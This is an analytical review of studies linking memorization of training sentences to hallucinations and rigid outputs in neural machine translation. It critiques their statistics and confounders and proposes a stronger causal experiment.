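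Studies of language models often use a different definition of memorization. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) removed the last word from 814 English idioms and counted an idiom as memorized if the model supplied the missing word. Given "crying over spilt ...", a model relying on general knowledge might suggest any liquid, but only one that knows the phrase should choose "milk". Two versions of GPT-2 completed 45% and 48% of the idioms, and two versions of BERT completed 28% and 38%. In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in six languages. GPT-4o completed 67% of the English idioms but only 26% of the Korean ones. It also understood memorized idioms better, choosing the right meaning for 96% of the English idioms it could complete and 90% of those it could not.

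Completing an idiom is not evidence of counterfactual memorization. A common idiom appears in many training sentences, so each of those sentences could have a low memorization value even if the model always completes the idiom correctly. A high value is more likely for an idiom that occurs only once or twice in the training data. So a high completion rate does not imply that sentences with idioms would be common in a memorized set like the one from 2021.

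None of these studies tested idiomatic training sentences as a separate group by inserting words into them and counting the hallucinations. The closest, *Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation* (Baziotis, Mathur and Hasler, 2023), varied the context around idioms. This had relatively little effect on translation models trained from scratch, like those of 2021, but more on models first trained on other text. If anything, this suggests that models trained from scratch handle idioms fairly stably. But the study examined how models translated the idioms, not whether whole translations became hallucinations, so it remains unknown whether idiomatic training sentences are more likely than others to cause hallucinations when slightly changed.

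## What can a comparison of memorized and random sentences show?

The comparison by Raunak and colleagues could support three claims of different strength. The weakest is an association, that the sentences with the highest memorization values produced more hallucinations than the random ones in this experiment. The second is that someone could use memorization values to predict which sentences are fragile before perturbing them. The third is causal, that memorizing a sentence made it fragile, so the same sentence would be more stable in a model that had not memorized it. The 2021 counts firmly establish the association and give some support to the prediction, but they cannot show whether memorization caused the fragility.

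### Testing the counts

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether two proportions differ by more than chance would produce, and it works even when some counts are very small. With the chrF ranking, 52 of the 200 sentences produced at least one hallucination. If fragility were unrelated to memorization, those could be any 52 of the 200, and the probability that exactly 51 of them belong to the memorized set would be

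C(100, 51) × C(100, 1) / C(200, 52) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value also includes the more extreme split, 52 against 0, and the mirror images of both.

| Score used to measure memorization | Fragile sentences, memorized set | Fragile sentences, random set | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| BLEU | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
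| Exact match | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.37 |

Chance cannot explain the differences in the first two rows. The third row gives no real evidence of a difference, but with only 12 fragile sentences, the test could easily miss a modest one. The three rows are not independent, because all the rankings come from the same corpus and presumably the same ten models, and the memorized sets may overlap.

The test assumes that the sentences are independent, but the corpus consists of transcribed talks, and several lines from one talk might be fragile for the same reason. This dependence would have to be extreme to matter. If each set were equivalent to only 20 independent sentences, the chrF result would be about 10 of 20 against 0 of 20, and the p-value would still be about 0.0004.

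Dependence is a much bigger problem for the total counts, because whatever makes a sentence fragile is present in all 30 of its trials. With the exact-match ranking, treating every trial as independent gives a p-value of about 0.00002 for 30 hallucinations against 5. The correct comparison, of 8 sentences with 4, gives 0.37.

The hallucinations counted by chrF cluster strongly in particular sentences. If each of the 3,000 trials in the memorized set had an independent 14.4% chance of failure, only about 1 sentence in 100 would have produced no hallucination across all 30 insertions. In fact, 49 of the 100 produced none, though some of these may not have passed the entry filter and so received no insertions. If all of them passed, the failure rate estimated from the 3,000 trials is no more precise than an estimate from about 620 independent trials. That figure assumes that the other 51 sentences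 all failed equally often, and any unevenness among them lowers it further.

### Prediction

According to the chrF result, a sentence from the very top of the ranking has about an even chance of being fragile. That would help someone who wants a short list of sentences to inspect, but the list would miss nearly all the fragile sentences in the corpus. Across the three random sets, 7 of 300 sentences (2.3%) produced a hallucination. If that rate holds for the roughly 149,000 sentences that Raunak and colleagues could rank, about 3,500 of them are fragile, and the memorized set contains 51 of those, or 1.5%. The estimate is rough, since 7 out of 300 is compatible with rates from about 1% to 5%, but even at 1% the memorized set would contain less than 4% of the fragile sentences.

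A prediction should also work on data that wasn't used to find the pattern, such as a second corpus, and it should do better than simpler predictors such as sentence length or repetition, which can be measured without ten training runs. If short or repetitive sentences were the ones that failed, memorization values would still predict failure, but only because the same sentences had high values.

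### Other differences between the two sets

A single property, such as being very short, could explain the whole gap between the sets only if it were far more common among the memorized sentences. If the property explains the gap, sentences with it fail at one rate and sentences without it fail at a lower rate, whichever set they belong to. The memorized set can then have 51 times the failure rate of the random set only if the property is at least 51 times as common in it. If every memorized sentence had the property, at most about 2% of the random sentences could have it. The true ratio of failure rates might be as low as 7 or 8, because the 95% confidence intervals run from 41% to 61% for the memorized set and from nearly 0% to 5.4% for the random set. Even then, a property only twice as common among memorized sentences could not explain the result.

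**Sentence length** could increase the gap if memorized sentences tend to be short, because an extra word may disturb a short input more. One word is a fifth of the length of a five-word input but less than a twentieth of a 25-word input. Raunak and colleagues do not report the lengths, but their printed examples suggest no great difference. The five German sentences from the top 100 have between 4 and about 11 words, and the five lower-ranked ones have between 6 and 9. In the larger 2023 study, longer sentences tended to have higher memorization values, which would reduce the gap. Short sentences are also common in transcribed speech, so they are unlikely to be 51 times as common in the memorized set. Length might explain some of the 51 failures, but probably not most.

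**The overlap score** also changes more abruptly on short texts. Suppose a model first translates a sentence as "they insisted that i was lying" and, after the insertion, as "and they claimed i lied". Both are good translations, but they have no word pair in common, so without smoothing the adjusted BLEU is zero and the second counts as a hallucination. A 25-word translation would rarely change so much that no word pair remained. If memorized sentences are shorter or more freely translated than random ones, this widens the gap between the two groups. It could cause a substantial number of good translations to be counted as hallucinations, particularly since *Finding Memo* (2022) suggests that a change near the start may stop the model from giving its memorized output. The new translation may then even be a correction. We can't tell from the counts how many of the 51 sentences this affected,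 but we could find out by reading the outputs.

**Repeated words** are a more serious candidate. Three of the five examples from the top 100 consist largely of repetition, which is rare in ordinary sentences, so repetition could well be 51 times as common in the memorized set. *Hallucination* mentions that commercial systems sometimes produce strange translations when a user enters the same word many times. Those inputs are unlikely to be training sentences, so repetition may cause strange translations even without memorization. If 60 of the 100 memorized sentences were repetitive, as the printed examples suggest, 85% of them would have to be fragile to explain all 51 failures, which is high but possible. However, the printed examples may be unusually strange, and a count of repetitive sentences in the whole memorized set could quickly rule this explanation out.

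**Rare words** would also increase the gap if they make translations unstable, because sentences that contain them tend to have higher memorization values. But many ordinary sentences contain a rare word. Rarity alone could explain the result only if almost none of the random sentences had one, even if every memorized sentence did. Rare words could still contribute in combination with an unusual structure or a loose reference translation.

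The entry filter probably removes more random sentences than memorized ones, because a model nearly reproduces a reference it has memorized. The removed sentences cannot add to the random set's failure count, so that set looks more stable than it is. But even if only 20 random sentences had passed the filter, the difference between 51 failures in 100 memorized sentences and 1 in 20 random ones would still have a p-value of about 0.0001. The failure rates would be about equal only if just two random sentences had passed.

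**Near-copies elsewhere in the corpus** probably affect the random set too. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) studied about 38,000 news articles that each had at least one near-duplicate in the training data. The number of near-duplicates correlated at −0.39 with memorization, since a model that has not trained on one article may still have trained on its copies. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that a small language model could reproduce examples with near-duplicates almost entirely, even though their own memorization scores were low. A random set may therefore include sentences that the model can reproduce because it trained on copies. If several slightly different copies also make a translation more stable, they lower the random count. This too could explain little of the gap, because even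 a rise from 1 to 10 would leave the random count far below 51.

None of these properties, except possibly repetition, is likely to explain the whole difference by itself. A combination could, because sentences that are short, repetitive and loosely translated may be overrepresented in the memorized set, relative to the random set, far more than sentences with any one of these properties.

Even if the memorized and random sentences matched perfectly on all these properties, a deeper problem would remain, because the memorization value partly measures how odd a sentence is. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, point out that image classifiers fit almost all their training examples. Models trained on an example therefore have an average score close to 1 on it, so its memorization value is roughly 1 minus the average score of models trained without it. Ranking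 images by memorization is then almost the same as ranking them by how hard they are to predict from the rest of the data.

The two rankings are less alike for text, where the hardest examples have low memorization values, as Zhang and colleagues also found for documents. Odd sentences that the model failed to memorize would make an ideal comparison group. If slight changes to them caused hallucinations as often as slight changes to the memorized ones, memorization would not be the cause. But the 2021 procedure could have included few, if any, of these sentences, because a model that has not learned the reference often produces output too different from it to pass the entry filter.

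### Noisy values and the choice of the top 100

The memorization values are themselves uncertain, because on average fewer than four of the ten models had not trained on a given sentence. For about one in six of the sentences that Raunak and colleagues kept, exactly two models had not, assuming independent random subsets. Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 models for the large ImageNet collection of photographs and 4,000 for two smaller image datasets. They also proved that the expected squared error of their estimator is at most

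1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

where t is the number of models and p is either the share of the data in each subset or the share left out, whichever is smaller. With 2,000 models trained on 70% subsets, the square root of this limit is about 0.05. With ten models and the subset size used in 2021, it is 0.91, which guarantees almost nothing for a value that normally lies between 0 and 1. This is a worst case, so the actual errors were surely much smaller.

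The 2023 translation study is a better guide to their size. When Dankers and colleagues computed memorization values with BLEU, the values from one group of 20 models correlated at 0.84 with those from another 20. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability changes with the number of measurements, gives a correlation of about 0.72 for two groups of ten models, so noise would cause a little over a quarter of the variation in the values. This is only a rough estimate, because the 2021 corpus was smaller and less strictly filtered. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings of documents varied considerably with few models and became nearly stable only with about 96.

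This much noise would have little effect on a comparison of the upper and lower halves of a ranking, but large errors are much more likely to matter when only the top 100 of 149,000 sentences are picked. Suppose that 2.3% of the sentences are erratic, meaning that their translations vary greatly between training runs and collapse easily when someone adds a word. Suppose also that models memorize these sentences no more than others on average, but that their estimated memorization values spread 1.6 times as widely around that average. If both groups of values follow bell curves, erratic sentences will fill about half of the top 100. The experiment would then find roughly the 51 fragile sentences it did, even though memorization had no effect on fragility. For this to happen, the noise in the erratic sentences' values would have to be about two and a half times as large as in the others, which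 is a lot but not absurd for sentences that models translate so inconsistently.

Raunak and colleagues partly answered this objection by restricting the comparison to sentences that at least four models had not trained on, and the gap stayed large. But the restriction raises the average number of such models only from 3.9 to 4.8, so it improves the estimates only modestly. Training another ten models and recomputing the memorization values would be a more convincing check. Sentences that the models had memorized would mostly stay near the top, while those that ranked high by luck would mostly drop. Feldman and Zhang checked their image results this way with two groups of 2,000 models and found almost no selection bias in the memorization values.

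### What the extremes leave out

Comparing the top of a ranking with a sample of the rest detects a relationship efficiently but exaggerates its strength in the whole corpus. In the chrF comparison, the correlation between being in the memorized set and being fragile is 0.57. But half of the 200 sentences compared come from the memorized set, while only about one in 1,500 sentences in the corpus does. If 2.3% of all the other sentences are fragile, the correlation across the corpus is about 0.08, and membership in the memorized set accounts for less than 1% of the variation in fragility.

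Comparing two groups also cannot show how the risk changes with the memorization value. The risk might rise steadily, or it might stay flat up to 0.6 and then jump, and either pattern would produce the same two counts. The follow-up test with rising thresholds does not clearly distinguish the two patterns either, because its pools of sentences overlapped. The difference matters because a steady rise would make thousands of moderately memorized sentences somewhat fragile, while a jump would limit the problem to a handful.

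The counts also don't measure how often such a failure would occur in ordinary use. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins criticize earlier research for relying on artificial settings that amplify hallucinations. They instead examined translations of ordinary text from the same domain as the training data.

The results may also differ for other perturbations, corpora and models. Misspellings, deletions or words added at the end might produce a smaller gap or none. A sentence's memorization value also depends on the dataset. Dankers and colleagues compared the values of sentence pairs that appeared in both of their English–Dutch datasets, and the values correlated strongly but often differed considerably in size. Longer training can also raise the value. When Zhang and colleagues trained language models for 60 passes through the data, the memorization values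 of about 59% of the news articles rose throughout. Architecture may matter less, since Feldman and Zhang found that different image classifiers memorized similar examples if their accuracy was similar.

### A stronger experiment

A direct test of cause would perturb the same sentence in models that trained on it and models that did not. The estimator already provides such models, because each one trains on a random subset. In the general definition that Zhang and colleagues give, the score can be any measure of how a model performs on an example. Replacing translation quality with failure under perturbation gives

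effect of training on fragility = failure rate in models trained with the sentence − failure rate in models trained without it

The sentence has the same length, words and structure in both groups of models, so these can't explain a difference between the groups. The ten models from 2021 would already provide about 600 pairings of a memorized sentence with a model that had trained on it and about 400 with a model that had not. New models would be better for this test, however, because the sentences reached the top 100 partly through chance results from the original models.

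Suppose researchers choose 200 sentences with high memorization values and match each with a randomly drawn sentence that has a similar length, a similar amount of repetition and a rarest word that is equally rare. They train 40 new models, each on a random half of the corpus, so about 20 models have trained on any given sentence. For each model, they insert ten common words at the front, in the middle and at the end of each sentence, and count the sentences for which at least one insertion causes a hallucination. The table shows four patterns they might find, with invented percentages.

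| Explanation | High-value sentences, model trained on them | High-value sentences, model not trained on them | Matched sentences, model trained on them | Matched sentences, model not trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization makes sentences fragile | 40% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| The sentences are intrinsically odd | 40% | 41% | 4% | 5% |
| Length or another matched property is responsible | 40% | 41% | 39% | 40% |
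| Training on a sentence makes it more stable | 10% | 40% | 4% | 5% |

The first row would be strong evidence for memorization. Training on a high-value sentence raises its failure rate by 35 percentage points, while training on a matched sentence makes almost no difference, so training alone is not enough to make a sentence fragile. In the second row, the high-value sentences fail just as often in models that were not trained on them, which suggests they are unusual in some way that the matching did not capture. The fourth row would contradict the 2021 hypothesis and fit the idea that memorizing a rare example helps a model with similar inputs. A real result might well lie between the first two rows. If the high-value sentences failed 40% of the time in models trained on them and 20% of the time in models that were not, they would be fragile to begin with and training would make them more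 so. Dankers and colleagues later made a rougher comparison that included models not trained on the sentences.

A model that has not trained on the "gobble" sentence might translate it as "yum, yum, yum, yum", which is correct, but a filter that compares initial translations with the reference would reject it. People would therefore have to judge whether the initial translations are acceptable, and the researchers would compare only sentences that both groups of models translate acceptably. They should also report the results without this restriction, because it removes the sentences that are hardest to translate without training on them. To estimate the uncertainty, they should calculate one effect per sentence and average over the 200 sentences, rather than treat the thousands of insertions as separate evidence.

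Human judges should also read the outputs that the overlap score flags as hallucinations, along with a sample of those it does not flag, without knowing whether a sentence comes from the memorized or the random group. Guerreiro and colleagues fault earlier work for not checking whether its automatic detection methods were adequate, and they annotated more than 3,400 translations themselves. The three comparisons of 2021 flagged only 649 outputs, so judges could have read them all.

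The main drawback is having to train additional models, and the shortcuts look unreliable. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model's parameters would change if a given example were removed, but *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) warns that language models typically violate the assumptions behind them, which can strongly bias the results. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of an image classifier. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 examples with memorization values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Full retraining is feasible at the scale of these translation studies. Dankers and colleagues needed about six hours on one graphics processor to train a model on 500,000 sentence pairs, so 40 such models would take about 240 hours.

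## Does the finding hold in a larger study, and for the whole model?

Dankers and colleagues did not run the direct test described above, but parts of their 2023 study come close. They varied which sentence pairs a model trained on and measured how often it then hallucinated, which tests the broader claim about the whole model. They also looked up the memorization values of the sentences behind those hallucinations, which tests the narrower claim about the sentences themselves. These values are much less noisy than the 2021 values because they rest on 40 models per language pair instead of ten. The hallucination experiments covered only English–Dutch, since the five language pairs had given very similar results until then.

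### Removing part of the corpus

Each pair can be plotted by the two averages behind its memorization value. The horizontal axis shows the average score of the models that trained on the pair, and the vertical axis shows the average score of the models that did not. The memorization value is zero on the diagonal, where the two averages are equal, and grows with distance below it. The Alaska sentence, with scores of 0.80 and 0.22, lies well below the diagonal. Easy literal translations lie near the diagonal at the top right, and misaligned pairs, which models hardly learn at all, lie near it at the bottom left.

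Dankers and colleagues placed a grid of 55 points, spaced 0.1 apart, over the map. For each point, they removed the nearest pairs from the corpus, up to 750,000 source tokens, and trained three new models on the rest. If an average sentence has 15 tokens, each removal takes out about 50,000 of the million pairs, or 5%. Pairs with very high memorization values are rare, so removing the pairs nearest to a point with few pairs nearby also removes many with more moderate values.

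They tested the resulting models with a search that was much closer to the original 2018 search than the 2021 version was. It used 1,000 sentences, half from their own corpus and half from FLORES, a benchmark of Wikimedia text with expert translations. They inserted each of more than 300 tokens, including common and rare word pieces and punctuation marks, at four positions in each sentence. This gave over 1,200 altered versions of every sentence, compared with 30 in 2021. A model's hallucination tendency is the share of sentences for which at least one insertion caused a hallucination, using the usual cut-off of 0.01.

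Removing pairs with high memorization values tended to raise this figure the most, and BLEU also fell the most. If training on memorized sentences made a model hallucinate more, removing them should have lowered the figure. Removing pairs near the diagonal generally did the least harm.

In her thesis, Dankers adds the reverse experiment, training models only on the pairs around a single point. The table gives approximate ranges for both experiments, read from the axes of her charts. COMET is a neural network's estimate of translation quality.

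| Measure | Models trained without one region | Models trained on one region only |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU on FLORES | 23.0 to 23.6 | 2 to 10 |
| COMET on FLORES | 0.758 to 0.762 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Hallucination tendency | 0.4% to 0.6% | 0% to 20% |

The removals made very little difference. Between four and six of the 1,000 sentences (0.4% to 0.6%) produced a hallucination. Across the three models at each point, that would be about 12 hallucinations for the least harmful removal and 18 for the most harmful, a gap that chance alone would often produce. The trend is more credible than any single comparison because it appears across many points, but it is still weak.

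The result is also harder to interpret because 500 of the test sentences, half of the total, came from the corpus. Removing 5% of the corpus would, on average, also remove about 25 of these sentences from the training data. When only four to six sentences in the whole test produce hallucinations, one or two of those 25 could change the rate noticeably. Separate figures for the FLORES sentences would show whether the removals also made the models less stable on text from outside the corpus, which is what the broader claim is about.

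The models trained on one region differ far more from each other, and again the regions with high memorization values generally gave the best results. But a model with a BLEU score between 2 and 10 barely translates, so its reaction to an extra word is weak evidence of how a usable system would react. Results also varied widely among regions with the same memorization value. A low value can belong to a misaligned pair or to an easy literal one. The misaligned pairs were the least useful for BLEU, while the easy ones were the least useful for raising the probability of the reference translations.

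Neither experiment isolates the most extreme sentences. The memorized set in the 2021 study was about one sentence in 1,500. The same proportion of this corpus would be fewer than 700 pairs, and Dankers and colleagues left regions with fewer than 2,000 pairs out of their ranking. A few hundred very strongly memorized pairs could therefore still be harmful without affecting these results.

### Why highly memorized pairs might help

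Dankers offers two tentative reasons why these pairs are useful. First, they contain fewer repeated three-word sequences than other pairs, so the same number of tokens gives the model more varied material. Second, they may help a model reserve some probability for unusual words. When she removed pairs with high memorization values, tokens that already had low probabilities became even less likely. (An appendix to the 2023 paper describes this change as an increase, but the paper's main text agrees with the thesis.) She also suggests that the pairs' natural variation makes models more robust to inserted tokens, though she did not test this.

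The first reason leaves open whether memorization itself is useful. Varied sentences might improve a model because they cover more vocabulary and more kinds of phrases, and they might also be the sentences a model has to memorize. The removal experiment shows that training on such sentences helps, but it can't show that a model would be worse if it learned the same words and phrases without memorizing the individual sentences.

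### Choosing training data by predicted memorization

Dankers and colleagues next used the map to choose training data from a pool of 30 million English–Dutch pairs. Estimating memorization values for the whole pool would have required many large training runs, so they used the small neural network described earlier to predict each pair's position on the map from its length, word frequencies and other surface features. They then built three training sets with the same number of tokens. The first was a random sample of a million pairs. The second came from the region that had been best for the probability of reference translations, and the third from the region that had been best for BLEU and hallucination tendency. They trained three models on each set.

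The models trained on selected data did somewhat better than those trained on random data, with the largest relative improvement in hallucination tendency. Dankers later called the changes in performance "very minor" and said the models trained on selected data were equal to the others or slightly better. She suspects that more accurate predictions of memorization would have produced larger gains. The axis for hallucination tendency runs to 6%, ten times as far as in the removal experiment, so at least some of the models in this experiment probably hallucinated considerably more often than the models in that one.

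The improvement may have little to do with memorization. A pair can have a memorization value of 0.5 only if models trained on it score at least 0.5, which excludes the misaligned pairs at the bottom left of the map. Choosing pairs with high predicted values therefore also removes many bad translations, while random sampling does not. A set of easy literal translations from the top right would have been a better comparison, because it would also contain few misaligned pairs. The removal experiment did include such regions, so it is better evidence on this point, even though the differences it found were small.

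### Which sentences produced the hallucinations?

The results so far are about whole models. To see which sentences led to hallucinations, Dankers and colleagues pooled the hallucinations from both experiments and looked up the memorization value of each original, unaltered sentence. In the removal experiment, most models had trained on the sentence in question, and their hallucinations came disproportionately from sentences with high memorization values. The nine models in the data-selection experiment had not trained on those sentences, and their hallucinations were not linked to memorization value.

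The first half of this result agrees with what Raunak and colleagues found, although the larger study used a different language pair, a corpus about six times as large and far more varied insertions. It also covered sentences from the whole range of memorization values instead of singling out the top 100.

But the result may depend on very few sentences. Only the 500 test sentences from the corpus have memorization values, and each model in the removal experiment hallucinated on about five of the 1,000 sentences. Across about 165 models, there would be several hundred such cases, but the same dozen sentences could account for most of them.

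The 2023 paper shows how memorization values are distributed among the hallucinations, not the risk of hallucination at each value. Suppose 50 of the 500 sentences have high values and 450 have low ones, and six of the first group and nine of the second produce hallucinations. Most hallucinations then come from sentences with low values, although the risk is 12% for high values and only 2% for low ones. Conversely, if most of the test sentences had high values, hallucinations would cluster there even if the risk were the same at every value.

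The thesis addresses the second problem by comparing the average memorization value of sentences that produced hallucinations with the average for those that didn't. But it doesn't give a failure rate for each level of memorization, so it has no figure comparable to the 2021 counts and doesn't show how the risk changes with the memorization value.

### Are the untrained models a fair control?

Testing nine models that had not trained on the test sentences addresses the main weakness of the 2021 comparison. If the highly memorized sentences were fragile simply because they were odd, they should have been fragile for these models too. They did not stand out in these models, so training on them seems to have played some part. However, the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

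The nine models were trained on entirely different data, which was probably noisier, and extra hallucinations from other causes could hide a real link. Suppose odd sentences cause hallucinations 2% of the time and ordinary ones 0.2% of the time, whether or not a model has trained on them. In a stable model, the odd sentences are ten times as likely to cause one. If noisy training data adds 5 percentage points to both rates, they become 7% and 5.2%, and with so few hallucinations, the remaining difference would be hard to see. The link would seem to disappear in the models that hadn't trained on these sentences, even though memorization had never caused it.

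The entry filter could have a similar effect if Dankers and colleagues, who say they followed the 2018 procedure, kept that part of it. The filter would remove more of the highly memorized sentences for the nine untrained models than for the others, because the untrained models tend to translate those sentences badly from the start. The sentences most likely to fail might therefore never have received an insertion.

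The removal experiment could have provided a cleaner test of whether sentences with high memorization values fail more often in models trained on them. Each removed sentence was in the training data of some models but not others, and the models otherwise shared most of their data, so other differences in training data could hardly have explained a higher failure rate. The study does not report this comparison, which might have been inconclusive anyway with about five hallucinating sentences per model. The 40 models used to compute the memorization values would have been better suited to it.

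This control makes it somewhat more likely that training on a sentence contributes to its fragility, but a difference in noise or filtering could have produced the same pattern.

### How a sentence can help the model and still be fragile

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different inputs. The sentences most likely to cause hallucinations when altered are also among the most useful training examples for translating other sentences.

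Suppose a training pair about a bilge pump has a Dutch translation that leaves out half of the English sentence. A model can learn the Dutch term for a bilge pump from this pair and use it in new sentences. It also has to learn to leave out half the content when it sees this particular sentence. An extra word at the front might disturb that exception and ruin the translation, but the model would still know the term. Feldman's long-tail argument could therefore hold even for a sentence that is itself fragile.

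Fragile training sentences may also be too rare to have much effect on how often a model hallucinates overall. Suppose that 1% of the corpus is highly memorized and that 10% of those sentences are fragile. A test with 500 sentences from the corpus would include about five highly memorized ones, and fragility would cause only 0.5 failures on average. Even a small improvement on the other 495 sentences could outweigh that.

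Dankers draws the same distinction between individual examples and the whole system. This distinction is a reason not to delete highly memorized pairs to prevent hallucinations, because in ordinary use the deletion would bring little gain and might make the model slightly worse on other text. Adding similar examples, as Raunak and colleagues proposed, would at least keep the useful material.

### Follow-up work since 2023

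Nobody appears to have repeated these perturbation experiments. Dankers discusses the study in her 2025 thesis but mentions no replication. The closest follow-up, *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025), used much larger corpora, of 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, but counted hallucinations only on unaltered input.

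Dankers and Raunak studied distillation, a common way of making translation models smaller. A large "teacher" model trains on the original corpus and then translates all of its source sentences, and a smaller "student" trains on those translations instead of the original ones. They compared each student with a baseline model of the same size that had trained on the original translations. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations exactly than the baselines did, although only about 18% of the original translations had appeared in the teacher's output. The students also produced about 14% more detached hallucinations and, on average, 31% more oscillatory ones, though the oscillatory figure varied widely among the five language pairs.

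Among the small models, more memorization went together with more hallucinations. The teachers reproduced more of the original translations than either small model, yet they had the fewest oscillatory hallucinations. For French–German, the rates were 0.018% for the teacher, 0.045% for the baseline and 0.073% for the student. The teachers were larger and trained for longer, which may explain their stability, but their results show that a model can memorize more without hallucinating more in every way. Dankers and Raunak also estimated memorization values and grouped training pairs by them, but they compared the groups on translation quality and reproduction of the original translations, not on hallucinations, so the sentence-level link remains untested at this scale.

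They reduced oscillatory hallucinations by briefly training the teacher, before it translated the corpus, on 500,000 pairs whose translations it already reproduced almost exactly and with high confidence. Oscillatory hallucinations fell by 55% in the teachers and 59% in the students, while the same amount of extra training on random pairs increased them by 8% and 10%. Many of the chosen pairs were probably easy ones with low memorization values, so the improvement may come from clean data. Still, extra training only on translations the teacher could already reproduce made the models more stable.

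## Can a memorized sentence make the output too rigid instead?

The perturbation experiments described so far tested for fragile translations, which change too much when someone adds a word. A model can also be too rigid, repeating its old translation after a change that should have altered it. Vikas Raunak and Arul Menezes, who had both worked on the 2021 study, examined rigid responses a year later in *Finding Memo*.

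The main example is an English–German training pair. The English text is "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", and its German reference, "Warum in Peru studieren?", translates the question but leaves out the courses. A model trained on the pair reproduced this German text exactly, and its output stayed the same when the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "University", "Short" or "Summer".

### Extractive memorization

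Raunak and Menezes call this extractive memorization, adapting a definition from research on language models. Their test has three steps.

1. The model translates each training sentence with greedy decoding. The researchers keep the sentences for which the output matches the training translation exactly.
2. The model then translates shortened versions of these sentences, each consisting of only the first few words. The researchers look for the shortest beginning that still produces the whole training translation.
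3. If that beginning contains at most 75% of the words, the sentence counts as memorized.

For the Peru sentence, the shortest such beginning is the first four of its six words, or 67%. The test needs only one trained model, whereas calculating the memorization values in the earlier studies required 10 or 40.

The 75% limit is a compromise. A lower limit finds fewer sentences but gives stronger evidence of memorization, because the model must have produced their translations from less of the source. The translations found with a lower limit are also worse. Raunak and Menezes measured quality with COMET-QE, a neural network that scores a translation using the source but no reference translation. The average score was 53.98 with a limit of 60%, 33.7 with a limit of 40% and 0.02 with a limit of 20%.

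Some sentences that pass the test have correct training translations. One is "Madam President, Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen", whose last word is easy to guess. The problem appears only if the ending changes. In October 2022 the researchers replaced "gentlemen" with "CEOs" or "doctors" and entered the sentence into Google Translate, and the German still ended with "Damen und Herren" ("ladies and gentlemen"). Bing Translator made a similar mistake with a sentence offering help with further questions. The researchers chose these changes by hand and printed only two examples, which show that commercial systems could respond rigidly but not how often they did.

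### How common is it?

The main experiment used a large Transformer trained on 48.2 million English–German pairs, about 300 times as many as in the 2021 corpus. Raunak and Menezes tested 208,242 training sentences and found that 520 (0.25%) were extractively memorized.

The researchers sampled sentences according to how often they occurred, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole corpus. They took 100,000 sentences that occurred once, 100,000 that occurred twice and a few thousand that occurred three to five times. Of the sentences that occurred once, 174 (0.17%) were memorized, compared with 317 (0.32%) of those that occurred twice. With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The trend beyond two occurrences is much less certain, because those groups contain only 29 memorized sentences in total.

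Repeated translations tend to have lower counterfactual memorization values, the opposite of the pattern for extractive memorization, so the two measures select partly different sentences. A sentence like the Alaska example, whose translation leaves out something in the middle but includes the ending, can have a high memorization value even if the model needs the whole source to translate it. A formula used in hundreds of speeches may have a memorization value near zero and still be extractively memorized. Dankers and colleagues found that models readily learn to leave something out, so the Peru pair could well score high on both measures, but nobody has reported its memorization value.

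### The position of the change

To find out how rigid these translations are, Raunak and Menezes replaced one word at a time in each memorized sentence. They used BERT, a language model that can fill gaps in a text, to generate five substitutes that suited the context. They then counted how often the output remained exactly the same, and repeated the experiment with three other translation directions. The table gives the share of replacements that left the memorized output unchanged.

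| Direction and sentences | Change after the memorized beginning | Change within the beginning | Change to the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, all 520 | 51.65% | 16.65% | 8.00% |
| English–German, occurring once | 43.24% | 17.58% | 12.29% |
| Turkish–English, occurring once | 41.71% | 13.28% | 10.00% |
| English–Russian, occurring once | 78.08% | 43.62% | 24.26% |
| Russian–English, occurring once | 76.86% | 54.60% | 48.99% |

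Changes near the end of the sentence had the least effect in every row, though nearly half of them still altered the output of the English–German model. The beginning is enough to produce the memorized translation when nothing follows it, but a new ending can sometimes prevent it.

In the English–German model, changing the first word nearly always changed the output, often for the better. When the Peru sentence began with "You study" instead of "Why study", the German became "Sie studieren in Peru? Spanischkurse", which includes the Spanish courses. Raunak and Menezes suggest that the beginning of the sentence triggers the memorized translation, so changing the beginning makes the model translate normally again. They did not look inside the model to test this. The explanation also fits the Russian–English model less well, because almost half of the first-word changes there left the output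 intact.

The same sentence can be rigid at one end and sensitive at the other. However, this experiment counted outputs that stayed identical, while the 2021 fragility test counted outputs that had almost nothing in common with the earlier one. Many outputs fall between these extremes, including the new German version of the Peru sentence, so a survival rate of 8% does not mean that the other 92% of first-word changes caused hallucinations.

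### A better translation from the same model

Raunak and Menezes used this sensitivity to obtain better translations. They put an exclamation mark in front of each memorized sentence, translated the result, and deleted the exclamation mark from the output. For example, the training translation of "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" is "Viktor Emanuel II.", which omits the country. With "!" in front, the model wrote "! Viktor Emanuel II von Italien", which includes it. The model could evidently translate the whole phrase but did not when it received the exact training input.

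The procedure recovered new translations for 339 of the 520 sentences (65.2%). Their average COMET-QE score was 84.00, compared with 54.57 for the memorized translations. The researchers tried five symbols and reported results for "!" because it worked best. Since they chose it using the same sentences, the success rate on other memorized sentences might be somewhat lower.

The count of 339 may also include some translations whose only change was an added exclamation mark. The published procedure requires the new output to start with "!" and differ from the old one, but it compares the two before removing the exclamation mark. The released code may handle this differently. The average score still rose by almost 30 points, which implies that many translations changed substantially. However, COMET-QE is an automatic estimate, and the paper reports no human ratings to confirm the improvement.

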